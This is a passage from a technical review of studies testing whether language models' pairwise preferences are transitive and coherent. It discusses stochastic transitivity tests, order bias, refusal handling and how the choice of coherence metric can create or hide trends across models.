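Regenwetter and colleagues note that tests of the weak form can have extremely high false-positive rates in small samples when choice probabilities are near one half. This is the most important warning in this literature for trends across language models. Indecisive models have more pairs near one half, so noise can create a trend in pass rates just as it can in cycle rates.

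### The strong form in seven language models

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong form on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two people. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, repeated each version equally often, and labeled the options with random letters.

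To measure violations, they ordered the items in each triple by average win probability and recorded how far the outer pair fell short of the strong form:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T} \max\bigl(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the set of triples. The example with win probabilities of 80%, 70% and 75% contributes 0.05. Sampling error makes $D$ positive even for a perfect ranking, so the researchers estimated how large it would be from noise alone. They fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts the win probability for a pair from the gap between the two items' average win probabilities. They then ran a bootstrap test, simulating 1,000 data sets from that curve with the same number of answers per pair as the real data, and compared the real $D$ with the simulated ones.

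The test rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in nearly all cases. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mixing several wordings or orders could itself create such patterns, as the adviser's different buildings did, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Every published result was still significant at the 5% level, and most had p-values of 0.1%, the smallest that 1,000 simulations can give. This is strong evidence that prompt wording and option order don't explain all the inconsistency.

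The rejection rules out fewer models than it first seems to. Chawla and colleagues class the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues as assuming uniform noise, but that model allows a different variance for each outcome, so it can fail the strong form. Their simulations also rely on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together. If the cycle in the GPT-OSS example reflects the true win probabilities, it would contradict any single ranking. To rule out single rankings in general, the researchers would need to show that failures of the weak or moderate form are also more common than expected by chance.

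The size of the excess is more useful for studying trends than the verdict, since all seven models fail. The table gives the median excess of $D$ over its simulated average, in percentage points, across the eight combinations of wording and order:

| Model | City populations | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.02 | 8.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.12 | 3.29 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.67 | 2.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.68 | 7.76 |
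| Gemma 3 12B | 2.41 | 8.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 3.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.33 | 9.24 |

Qwen 3.6 35B is the most consistent of the seven models on city populations but fifth on the moral dilemmas. With parameter count as a crude proxy for capability, the rank correlation between size and excess is −0.94 for populations and −0.59 for the dilemmas. Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but a researcher who had only the population data would see an almost perfect trend.

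We would expect a steeper trend on factual tasks because facts such as city populations have a true order, so a model that knows them will give transitive answers whether or not it has coherent values. Moral dilemmas have no comparable order for a model to look up. A trend across a mix of factual and evaluative comparisons could therefore reflect growing knowledge.

### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the remaining inconsistency comes from several internally consistent orderings within one language model. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $e^{\theta_i}/(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j})$. Their version allows up to five sets of scores. For each answer, the model draws set $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows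 the scores in that set:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

They summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Bigr)$$

The effective number of orderings equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings share it equally. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The largest group tends to spare children and pregnant women, while the next largest tends to spare doctors and executives.

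On the same dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one effective ordering, Qwen 3.6 35B has 2.9 and DeepSeek-R1 14B has 4.9. But Gemma 4 31B has 3.1 when it compares jokes, the second-highest on that task. OLMo 3 7B has 4.9 for city populations and only one for half-lives. The researchers suspect that models without the relevant knowledge of half-lives produce a single uninformative ranking. A small number of orderings therefore does not show that a model is capable, or even that it is competent at the task.

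Adding orderings always makes a mixture model more flexible, so Chawla and colleagues tested theirs on pairs left out of the fit. The mixture predicted win probabilities at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The improvement was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for populations and jokes. This supports the idea of several orderings on the first two tasks, but it doesn't identify them uniquely. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise between items could produce the same results, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings. In simulations, the fit recovered up to four orderings well but got worse at five, so estimates near the cap of five are less reliable.

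Several orderings can't fully explain why the strong form fails. The effective number rounds to 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, but the strong form fails in all eight. Noise that varies between items could produce this pattern without any conflict between orderings.

### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling error by reading the probabilities that models assign to the answers "1" and "2" before producing any text. They asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers used six blocks of seven scenarios, from severe violations to mild ones, with 21 pairs in each block. They presented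 each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

The researchers compared three models of choice. The weak utility model applies weak stochastic transitivity to the whole set of options. The high certainty model requires choices to follow a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. The general random utility model allows any mixture of rankings. With seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality no longer guarantees that such a mixture exists, so they checked whether some weighted average of all 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities.

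| Language model | Weak utility | High certainty | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

No model passed any test on all 12 sets. The 60% pass rate for weak utility is still far above chance, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of winners among seven options are transitive. The gap between two models depends heavily on the definition of coherence. DeepSeek is close behind GPT-5.2 on one test, level with it on another and far behind on the third. The researchers ran all five models with reasoning turned off, and models that deliberate before answering might do better or worse.

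The results changed when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities. Every model except Llama 4 then passed both the weak utility and mixture tests, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test on each of its 12 sets. The four passing models had nearly identical average rankings, but for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's individual sets.

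This is partly mathematical, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. Averaging can therefore turn failures into passes on that test, but never the reverse. On the weak test it can do either. Researchers who pool wordings, item sets or option orders before testing for transitivity are measuring average choices, which may be more orderly than the choices in any one setting. If some models react more strongly than others to wording or order, pooling will also hide more inconsistency in them.

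### Cycles that cluster in a few items

In the moral values study, a single triple of scenarios was enough to fail a whole set. GPT-5.2 passed weak utility in ten sets and failed it in two, once in each order, because of the same triple in the second most severe block. In the three scenarios, an official interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy compares a woman to her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy American products. DeepSeek also failed on this triple in both orders.

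Violations cluster in the same way in the city population task. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted orderings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues report that 13.8% of triples with Denver violated the strong form, compared with 5.7% overall. On these figures, Denver appears in 6% of the triples but about 15% of the violations. Their appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for the same model and task, so the figures are better for comparing cities than as absolute levels. Qwen 2.5 14B's results were similarly inconsistent for Louisville.

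Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found even stronger clustering when four language models judged summaries of 30 news articles. A model compared eight summaries of each article in pairs, which gives 56 triples per article. When the models judged how coherent the summaries were, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples formed cycles, depending on the judge. Between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 17 of an article's 56 triples were cycles, close to the maximum of 20 that eight options allow.

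A pooled cycle rate therefore depends on which items the researchers include. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles with different spacing, and 13 of them showed the circular pattern on the original set, compared with six and eight on the others. If different models produce cycles on different items, changing the list could raise one model's score and lower another's. The triples in a study also share items, so thousands of them provide much less information than the same number of independent observations. To see how far a trend depends on particular items, researchers can drop or resample whole items, recalculate every model's score and refit the line.

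### How the test can change the trend

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, show that the choice of test can reverse a comparison. They gave 20 open-weight models five sets of gambles like Tversky's, each in six formats, and read the answer probabilities directly. Instruction-tuned models passed the weak form in an average of 24.4 of the 30 conditions, compared with 19.9 for base models, which lack that training. On the mixture test, the base models did better, averaging 28.5 passes compared with 24.9 for the instruction-tuned models.

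Indecisive models pass the mixture test easily. Three win probabilities of 50% give $0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$, the middle of the allowed range from 0 to 1, so a near-random model passes comfortably. A decisive model has probabilities close to 0 or 1, and one inconsistent pair can put it outside the range. Raising the temperature pushes probabilities towards one half, and as Song and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0, average passes on the mixture test rose from 25.2 to 28.1. They attribute the rise to the arithmetic rather than to better preferences. If models become more decisive as they become more capable, mixture passes could fall with capability while weak-form passes rise.

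Sample size also matters when researchers estimate win probabilities from repeated answers. The triple with true win probabilities of 80%, 70% and 75% violates the strong form by five points. A simple one-sided test at the 5% level, comparing the 75% with the 80%, would detect this violation about 10% of the time with 20 answers per pair and about 85% of the time with 1,000. The same model could therefore pass in a study that asks each question 20 times and fail in one that asks it 1,000 times.

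By contrast, a plain count of cycles among majority choices tends to fall as models answer each question more times, because the extra answers remove noise. Pass rates are therefore comparable only between models that answered the same questions the same number of times.

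## Order bias, refusals and unparseable answers

Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and pool ten answers from each order, a procedure known as order averaging. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome ten times, and they record the pair as a 50–50 split, even though these answers don't show which outcome the model prefers.

Other designs give the same replies very different scores. With single answers in random order, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, an always-"A" model acts like a coin-flipper, and about a quarter of its triples form cycles. If researchers instead presented every pair in the order of a master list, the outcome higher on the list would always win, and the model would look perfectly decisive and transitive. With order averaging, the model's answers split evenly on every pair, so its average confidence is exactly 50%, lower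 than the simulated coin-flipper's 58.7%.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Most researchers treat order effects as a nuisance and average over option orders to remove them, but Mazeika and colleagues argue that they are a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference when the prompt allows only "A" or "B". In their example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car. It answers "A" whichever option comes first, but its choice changes when the money rises to $10,000 or falls to $1,000. A person who valued the car at roughly $3,000 might behave the same way.

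Mazeika and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that order effects indicate neutrality, and they call the evidence strong. In pairs where neither outcome got 70% of the answers, GPT-4o often favoured the letter "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", as if each had a default reply. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to order-averaged data also predicted held-out comparisons much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

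The better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is never indifferent would also show it. Suppose a model ignores the outcomes and says "A" in 40% of its answers, and in the rest picks the higher-ranked outcome 95% of the time. It then picks the higher-ranked outcome 97% of the time when that outcome is option A and 57% of the time when it is option B. If researchers ask about each pair 20 times in one randomly chosen order, the majority almost always favours the higher-ranked outcome when it is option A, but only 73% of the time when it is option B. Utilities that recovered the ranking exactly would therefore have an accuracy of about 87%. If researchers instead ask ten times in each order, the accuracy rises to 99.9%. The improvement shows that position was distorting the answers, but it doesn't show why.

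Accuracy is also a poor measure for detecting indifference, because it gives a utility model no particular credit for correctly predicting an even split.

### The random-choice parameter

The 40% in this example is a lapse rate, the share of answers that have nothing to do with the options. It corresponds to the coin-toss probability $\alpha$ in the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues, who included it because language models often refuse to choose, or say that they are picking at random. If $p$ is the win probability in the remaining answers, the effective win probability is

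$$w = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

The formula covers random picks and, if the order is random, answers that follow position. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $p = 0.95$, $w$ is 0.77. The cycle probability with one answer per pair, $w(1-w)$, is then about 18%, compared with about 5% for the same model without lapses, even though the ranking is the same. Twenty order-averaged answers per pair would reduce the 18% to about 0.1%.

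Lapses cap every win probability at $1-\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the lapse rate. With a lapse rate of 40%, even $500,000 beats $10 only 80% of the time. A model that is only unsure about close calls would choose the $500,000 nearly every time, so researchers can estimate the lapse rate from a few obvious comparisons. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* has no lapse parameter, so it can only account for the cap by moving utilities closer together or making them noisier. As a result, a model that sometimes ignores the question will appear to have weaker preferences about everything.

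### A push that matters only in close calls

If order effects express indifference, they should appear only in close calls, whereas lapses should affect every pair. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides a way to compare these predictions. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, totaling 1.35 million trials. Each model rated both courses of action on numerical scales, to measure its position without asking for a binary choice. Huang then asked yes/no questions in matched versions that swapped "approve" for "oppose" and changed which answer came first.

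The wording and position effects were largest where a model's ratings were nearly balanced, and vanished where it clearly favoured one course. That fits the indifference account and counts against lapses as the main explanation. But a constant push towards one response would produce the same pattern, and this is how Huang models it:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance, $m$ is the size of the push, $s$ is the amount of hedging (a smaller value means a more decisive model), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The two signs stand for the two versions of the question. The push determines the answer when $\theta$ is near zero, but is too small to change it when $\theta$ is far from zero.

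Order bias differs from indifference because it can hide a real preference. Suppose a model would choose the horse over the kayak 88% of the time if position had no effect (log-odds of 2), but being listed first adds 6 to an option's log-odds. The model then picks the horse 99.97% of the time when it is listed first and 1.8% of the time when it is listed second. Averaged over both orders, the model picks the horse 51% of the time, so the researchers record near-indifference despite the model's clear preference.

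Smaller changes to the $3,000 example could help distinguish indifference from a preference masked by order bias. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should pick $3,500 over the car in both orders. Suppose it instead answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that was indifferent between the car and each of those sums would also have to be indifferent between $2,500 and $3,500, which is hard to believe. The published comparison uses only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, so order bias could mask preferences over a wide range of amounts.

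Mazeika and colleagues also report that order effects become rare in larger models. The bias may be weaker in those models, or there may be fewer close choices for it to change. Huang's results for Gemini 3 Flash show how having few close choices can mislead. The model's average bias was close to zero, but it was nearly indifferent on only three of the dilemmas, and in the fit the average came from two large biases in opposite directions, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first option. The models' biases did not follow scale or release date, so there is little reason to assume that the problem fades as models improve.

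### Removing the most biased models

Wang and colleagues measured position bias in 20 models with a Bradley–Terry model that includes a constant bonus for the first option. They express the bonus in Elo points, where a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1. A model with a bias of 200 points picks its favoured position 76% of the time when the options are equally attractive.

The largest bias was 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option, for Llama 3.3 70B on tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. A hypothetical model that would follow a perfect ranking 95% of the time without order bias would follow it only 53% of the time with a bias this large, if it answered each pair once with the options in random order. Its cycle probability would be 25%, the same as if it chose at random, so a cycle count at this level of bias gives almost no information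 about the model's ranking.

Wang and colleagues removed every model with a position bias of at least 200 points in either direction to see how much this bias contributed to the trend. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the log of cycle probability weakened from −0.67 with 20 models to −0.60 with 14 ($p = 0.02$). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 ($p = 0.13$). On the GDPval tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across six alternative measures of capability before the exclusion, and was −0.25 with 13 models after it ($p = 0.42$). The researchers acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases could have inflated the GDPval trend.

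The exclusion doesn't show that the GDPval trend was an artefact. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the data are compatible both with no trend and with one as strong as before. The exclusion also removed four of the six least capable models in each dataset, which narrowed the range of capability. A narrower range tends to weaken a correlation even when the underlying relation is unchanged.

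Wang and colleagues still consider the unfiltered results more representative, since they count position-driven cycles as incoherent. That is a good reason to keep all the models when testing whether the choices of more capable models form fewer cycles in practice, but a poor one when testing whether those models rank the tasks themselves more coherently. The second question is closer to what people usually mean by an emerging value system. The filtered analysis is aimed at it, but discards models instead of correcting their answers. Asking about every pair in both orders would have let the researchers keep all 20 models.

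The study's measure of preference strength leaves out the position bonus and still rises with capability on GDPval ($r = 0.55$), but order bias can affect this measure too. If a model picks the first task almost every time, its answers contain little information about the tasks. The fitting penalty pulls poorly supported scores towards zero, so the model's preferences can look weak only because order bias has hidden them.

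Reasoning also complicates the comparison, because models that reason before answering showed less order bias. On GDPval, the average size of the bias was 101 points for models that always reason first or choose when to, and 417 points for models that do not reason. All six models that the filter removed from the Quora analysis answered without reasoning. Huang found that maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model still favoured one answer word, so order averaging alone wouldn't have removed all the bias from its answers.

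### Three ways to handle a refusal

Some models decline to choose when given a forced choice. Researchers can drop the missing answers, count them as ties, or keep prompting the model until it picks an option. All three methods are defensible, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Suppose a model has a win probability of 95% on half of the pairs and 60% on the other half. Its average confidence is 77.5% if it answers everything. The table shows what happens if it refuses half of the close pairs, perhaps because it finds them hard, or half of the firm pairs, perhaps because they involve sensitive subjects:

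| Treatment of refused pairs | Refuses half of the close pairs | Refuses half of the firm pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Count them as 50–50 | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Force an answer | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The last row assumes that forced answers follow the model's usual preferences. They may instead depend on the order of the options, in which case averaging over both orders turns them into ties.

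Suppose a weak model and a capable model both have exactly these preferences, but only the capable one refuses half of the close pairs. If the researchers drop the refusals, confidence appears to rise with capability, from 77.5% to 83.3%. If they count the refusals as ties, it appears to fall from 77.5% to 75.0%. If only the weak model refuses, both apparent trends reverse. Dropping close pairs will usually lower the cycle rate too, since most cycles occur among them.

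Refusing only some of the repeated questions causes subtler errors. A model that picks at random and refuses half the time leaves ten usable answers out of 20, which raises its expected confidence from 58.8% to 62.3%. Refusals can also stop averaging over the two orders from cancelling order bias. If a model always says "A" but refuses five of the ten prompts in which the kayak comes first, the horse gets ten of the 15 remaining answers, or 67%. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the horse's share separately for each order (100% and 0%) and then averaging the two, which gives 50%.

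### How often models decline to choose

Recent studies find that refusal and neutrality rates differ widely across models, which can distort a trend more than similar rates would. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. When the researchers allowed the same replies in concrete dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still picked a side in most of them, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

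Models also differ in how often they choose neither option when offered an alternative. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to the two original responses to each dilemma. Closed-weight models were especially likely to choose the compromise, in some cases for about half of all decisions or more. A forced choice would have recorded a preference between two responses that these models often did not choose when they had alternatives.

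By contrast, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that models rarely used an option to flip a coin between two patients who needed a transplant. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most often, but still much less than human participants. Four other wordings of this option, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", made little difference for most models. The low rates may mean that the models were rarely indifferent. Without the coin-flip option, only 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers went against its majority choice, compared with 17.3% for people.

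These results don't show whether "always A" means indifference. A direct test would be to offer a neutral option on the pairs where a model's answer changes with the order, and see whether the model chooses it.

Mahajan and colleagues also found that a capability trend depended on how they handled neutral answers. For 16 models, they measured how well the values a model ranked highly in the abstract matched those it favoured in dilemmas, and compared this agreement with capability. The rank correlation was −0.2 ($p = 0.47$) when the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. It was 0.58 ($p = 0.02$) when the models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions and the researchers dropped those answers, and −0.04 ($p = 0.88$) when they also allowed and dropped neutral answers in the dilemmas.

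Agreement between abstract and concrete choices isn't the same as preference coherence, and correlations based on 16 models are imprecise. The ordinary Pearson correlation in the middle condition was only 0.42 ($p = 0.11$). Still, the shift is large enough to suggest that a rule about neutral answers can determine whether researchers report a trend.

### Answers that software cannot read

A reply can also contain a clear choice in a form the software can't parse. A small model might write "the kayak, because I enjoy the water" when the software accepts only a single letter. If such failures are more common in weak models, dropping these replies removes data mainly from the low-capability end of the trend line.

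A careless program can make a worse error by counting a refusal as a preference. If it searches for the first capital A or B, it will count "As an AI, I have no preferences" as a vote for option A. The model will then seem to have a strong position bias, and after order averaging it will seem indifferent. Reading answer probabilities directly, as Wasson and colleagues did in their study of moral values, can cause a similar problem. If a model gives "1" a probability of 2%, "2" a probability of 1% and everything else 97%, rescaling the first two to add up to 100% produces a 67% preference for "1", even though the model would almost certainly have given neither answer.

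Unreadable answers and measured bias can occur together. In Huang's study, the two models with the largest apparent yes/no biases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, also had fewer complete sets of readable answers than planned. Huang also gave the two Gemini models, but not the Claude or GPT models, an extra instruction to keep their replies in a readable format. Small differences like these can appear as differences between developers in the final plot.

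Researchers can instead let models answer in their own words and have a second model classify the decision. Huang tried this with 21 configurations, using classifiers from two model families. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned the same response to opposite sides. The resulting positions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings. This method requires a second model, but it records "no clear commitment" as a separate category, so researchers can count these answers for each model before deciding how to handle them.

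## Coherence scores with floors, ceilings and thresholds

Researchers condense thousands of win probabilities into one score per model, and the formula they choose can change the shape of a trend. Average confidence can't rise above 100%, and cycle probability can't fall below zero. Near such a limit, a score barely moves even when the model changes a lot. Other scores have a threshold. Held-out utility accuracy, for instance, depends only on whether each probability is above or below one half, so a tiny shift in a probability near one half can turn a wrong prediction into a correct one.

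### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about this problem in connection with capabilities. In the early 2020s, several teams reported that language models had "emergent abilities", meaning that small models did no better than chance on some tasks and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $p$, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability roughly $p^L$. Models with per-digit accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90% would get 3%, 17% and 59% of five-digit answers right, while their average number of wrong digits would fall evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

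Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the corrections each answer needed instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the tasks scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that another researcher had marked as emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the choice of analysis had created some of the reported cases, but they did not rule out real emergence.

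Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied by training more than 30 models from scratch and plotting their performance against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of mathematical word problems, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. On the two exam benchmarks, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues switched to continuous metrics, including the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score improved before the turning point, but it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

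Continuous coherence scores need a similar baseline. A utility model that predicts 50% for every pair has a Brier score of 0.5 when squared errors are summed over both options. If the score improves from 0.6 for a small model to 0.5 for a larger one, the predictions have become less overconfident, but there is still no evidence of a ranking.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, traced some jumps to random variation between training runs. They trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. A researcher who trains one model per size will see a jump whenever models of neighbouring sizes fall into different groups, even if the share of successful runs rises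 gradually with size.

Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that included 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near 0% because the model failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached 25% or more. The runs fell into the same two groups when measured by loss, which is a continuous metric.

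Both results matter for coherence plots, where each point usually comes from one training run, so a gap between two models of similar size could be due to chance. A model that hasn't learned to reply with a letter would do badly on both MMLU and a forced-choice preference test, so learning the format could make capability and coherence appear to jump together.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures but still reports discontinuities. A sudden rise in a thresholded coherence score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in preferences unless a continuous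 score rises at the same point.

### Ladders with seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use a demanding threshold to challenge the claim that coherence grows with capability. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome taken from *Utility Engineering*. Each outcome and its variants form a seven-step ladder along which one property improves, such as the quality of a generator.

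They then used GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept 100. For a ladder to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the intended order. A third check, on whether each step changed only the intended property, was more lenient. Only nine ladders passed it outright, but the researchers did not exclude ladders for an inconclusive result, which 115 had.

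Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, answering 20 times per pair, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. The study covers 16 model configurations, because several models appear both with and without reasoning. It has four main measures:

- Within-ladder accuracy is the share of direct comparisons between two steps of a ladder in which the model picks the better one.
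- Strict monotonicity is the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next.
- Isotonic $R^2$ measures how closely a curve follows the best-fitting line that only rises or only falls, with 1 as a perfect fit.
- The trend rate is the share of curves that rise significantly according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for an ordered trend across groups.

The averages were 97.3%, 59.5%, 0.932 and 77.2%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the ladders but lack the consistent ordering that coherence requires.

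The figure of 59.5% looks worse than it is because a single dip fails the whole curve. If each of the six moves up the ladder avoids a dip with probability $s$, independently of the others, the pass rate is $s^6$. Rates of 0.80 and 0.96 per move give pass rates of 26% and 78%. These are close to the actual results for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning (25.3%) and Opus 4.6 with reasoning (80.1%), so the 55-point gap between the two models could come from a gap of about 17 points per move. On a ladder with only three steps, and so two moves, the same rates per move would give pass rates of 64% and 92%.

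Real moves are not independent, because neighbouring moves share a win rate. If the win rate at step 4 is too high by chance, a dip is less likely on the move into that step and more likely on the move out of it. Seven different numbers in random order have a 1 in 5,040 chance of rising all the way, compared with 1 in 64 under the simple formula. The per-move rates are therefore only a rough guide.

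### Flat curves

Strict monotonicity also has the opposite weakness, because it allows ties and so passes a completely flat curve. A model that always picks the comparison statement has seven win rates of zero and passes. So does a model that always answers "A", with an order-averaged win rate of 50% at every step. Both would score 100%. A model that answers at random, with 20 answers per step, would pass only about 0.2% of the time, although none of the three models' answers depend on what the ladder offers.

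A flat curve can reflect sensible choices. Someone choosing between a generator and a large fall in global poverty should probably choose the fall in poverty, however good the generator is. But the curve provides little evidence about whether better generators would be chosen more often if the two options were closer in value.

Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. With reasoning, it came first of the 16 configurations on strict monotonicity and last on the trend rate, at 58.0%. It could still distinguish better steps from worse ones, since it picked the better one in about 98% of direct comparisons.

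Another test by Ajayi and colleagues also suggests that many of Opus's choices depended mainly on the comparison statement. They predicted held-out choices from the step and the statement, and measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn loss. They then shuffled the step labels, so only the statement carried useful information. The AUC for Opus was still 0.76, the highest of any model.

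Across the 16 configurations, the rank correlation between strict monotonicity and the trend rate is −0.58. Models that do well on one measure tend to do badly on the other, although both are meant to measure an orderly response to the ladder. The rank correlation between strict monotonicity and isotonic $R^2$ is 0.45, or 0.72 without GLM-4.5 Base.

GLM-4.5 Base, a model without post-training, came last on strict monotonicity (10.1%) but second on both isotonic $R^2$ (0.964) and the trend rate (87.4%). The scoring method is a likelier explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the model's curves run in the wrong direction. They scored this model from its answer probabilities, so a curve fails if it dips even from 50.3% to 50.2%. Sampled answers at temperature 0 would usually not show such a small change. Curves running in the wrong direction would be hard to reconcile with the high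 trend rate, which counts only rising curves.

The other two measures have limits of their own:

- Isotonic $R^2$ has a high floor. Seven random values from a bell curve average about 0.27 for the best rising line, and up to 0.53 if the researcher may choose between rising and falling lines. It is also undefined for a flat curve, which has no variation to explain.
- The trend rate can exaggerate small changes. If a model repeats the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt at temperature 0, a curve contains only 14 distinct answers, two for each step. The test treats them as 140 independent answers, so one changed answer at the top step is enough for a p-value below 0.001.

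### The three sizes of GPT-5.4

Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, which allows a comparison within one model family:

| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-ladder accuracy, no reasoning | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Within-ladder accuracy, reasoning | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Strict monotonicity, no reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| Strict monotonicity, reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |
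| Isotonic $R^2$, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| Isotonic $R^2$, reasoning | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.914 |
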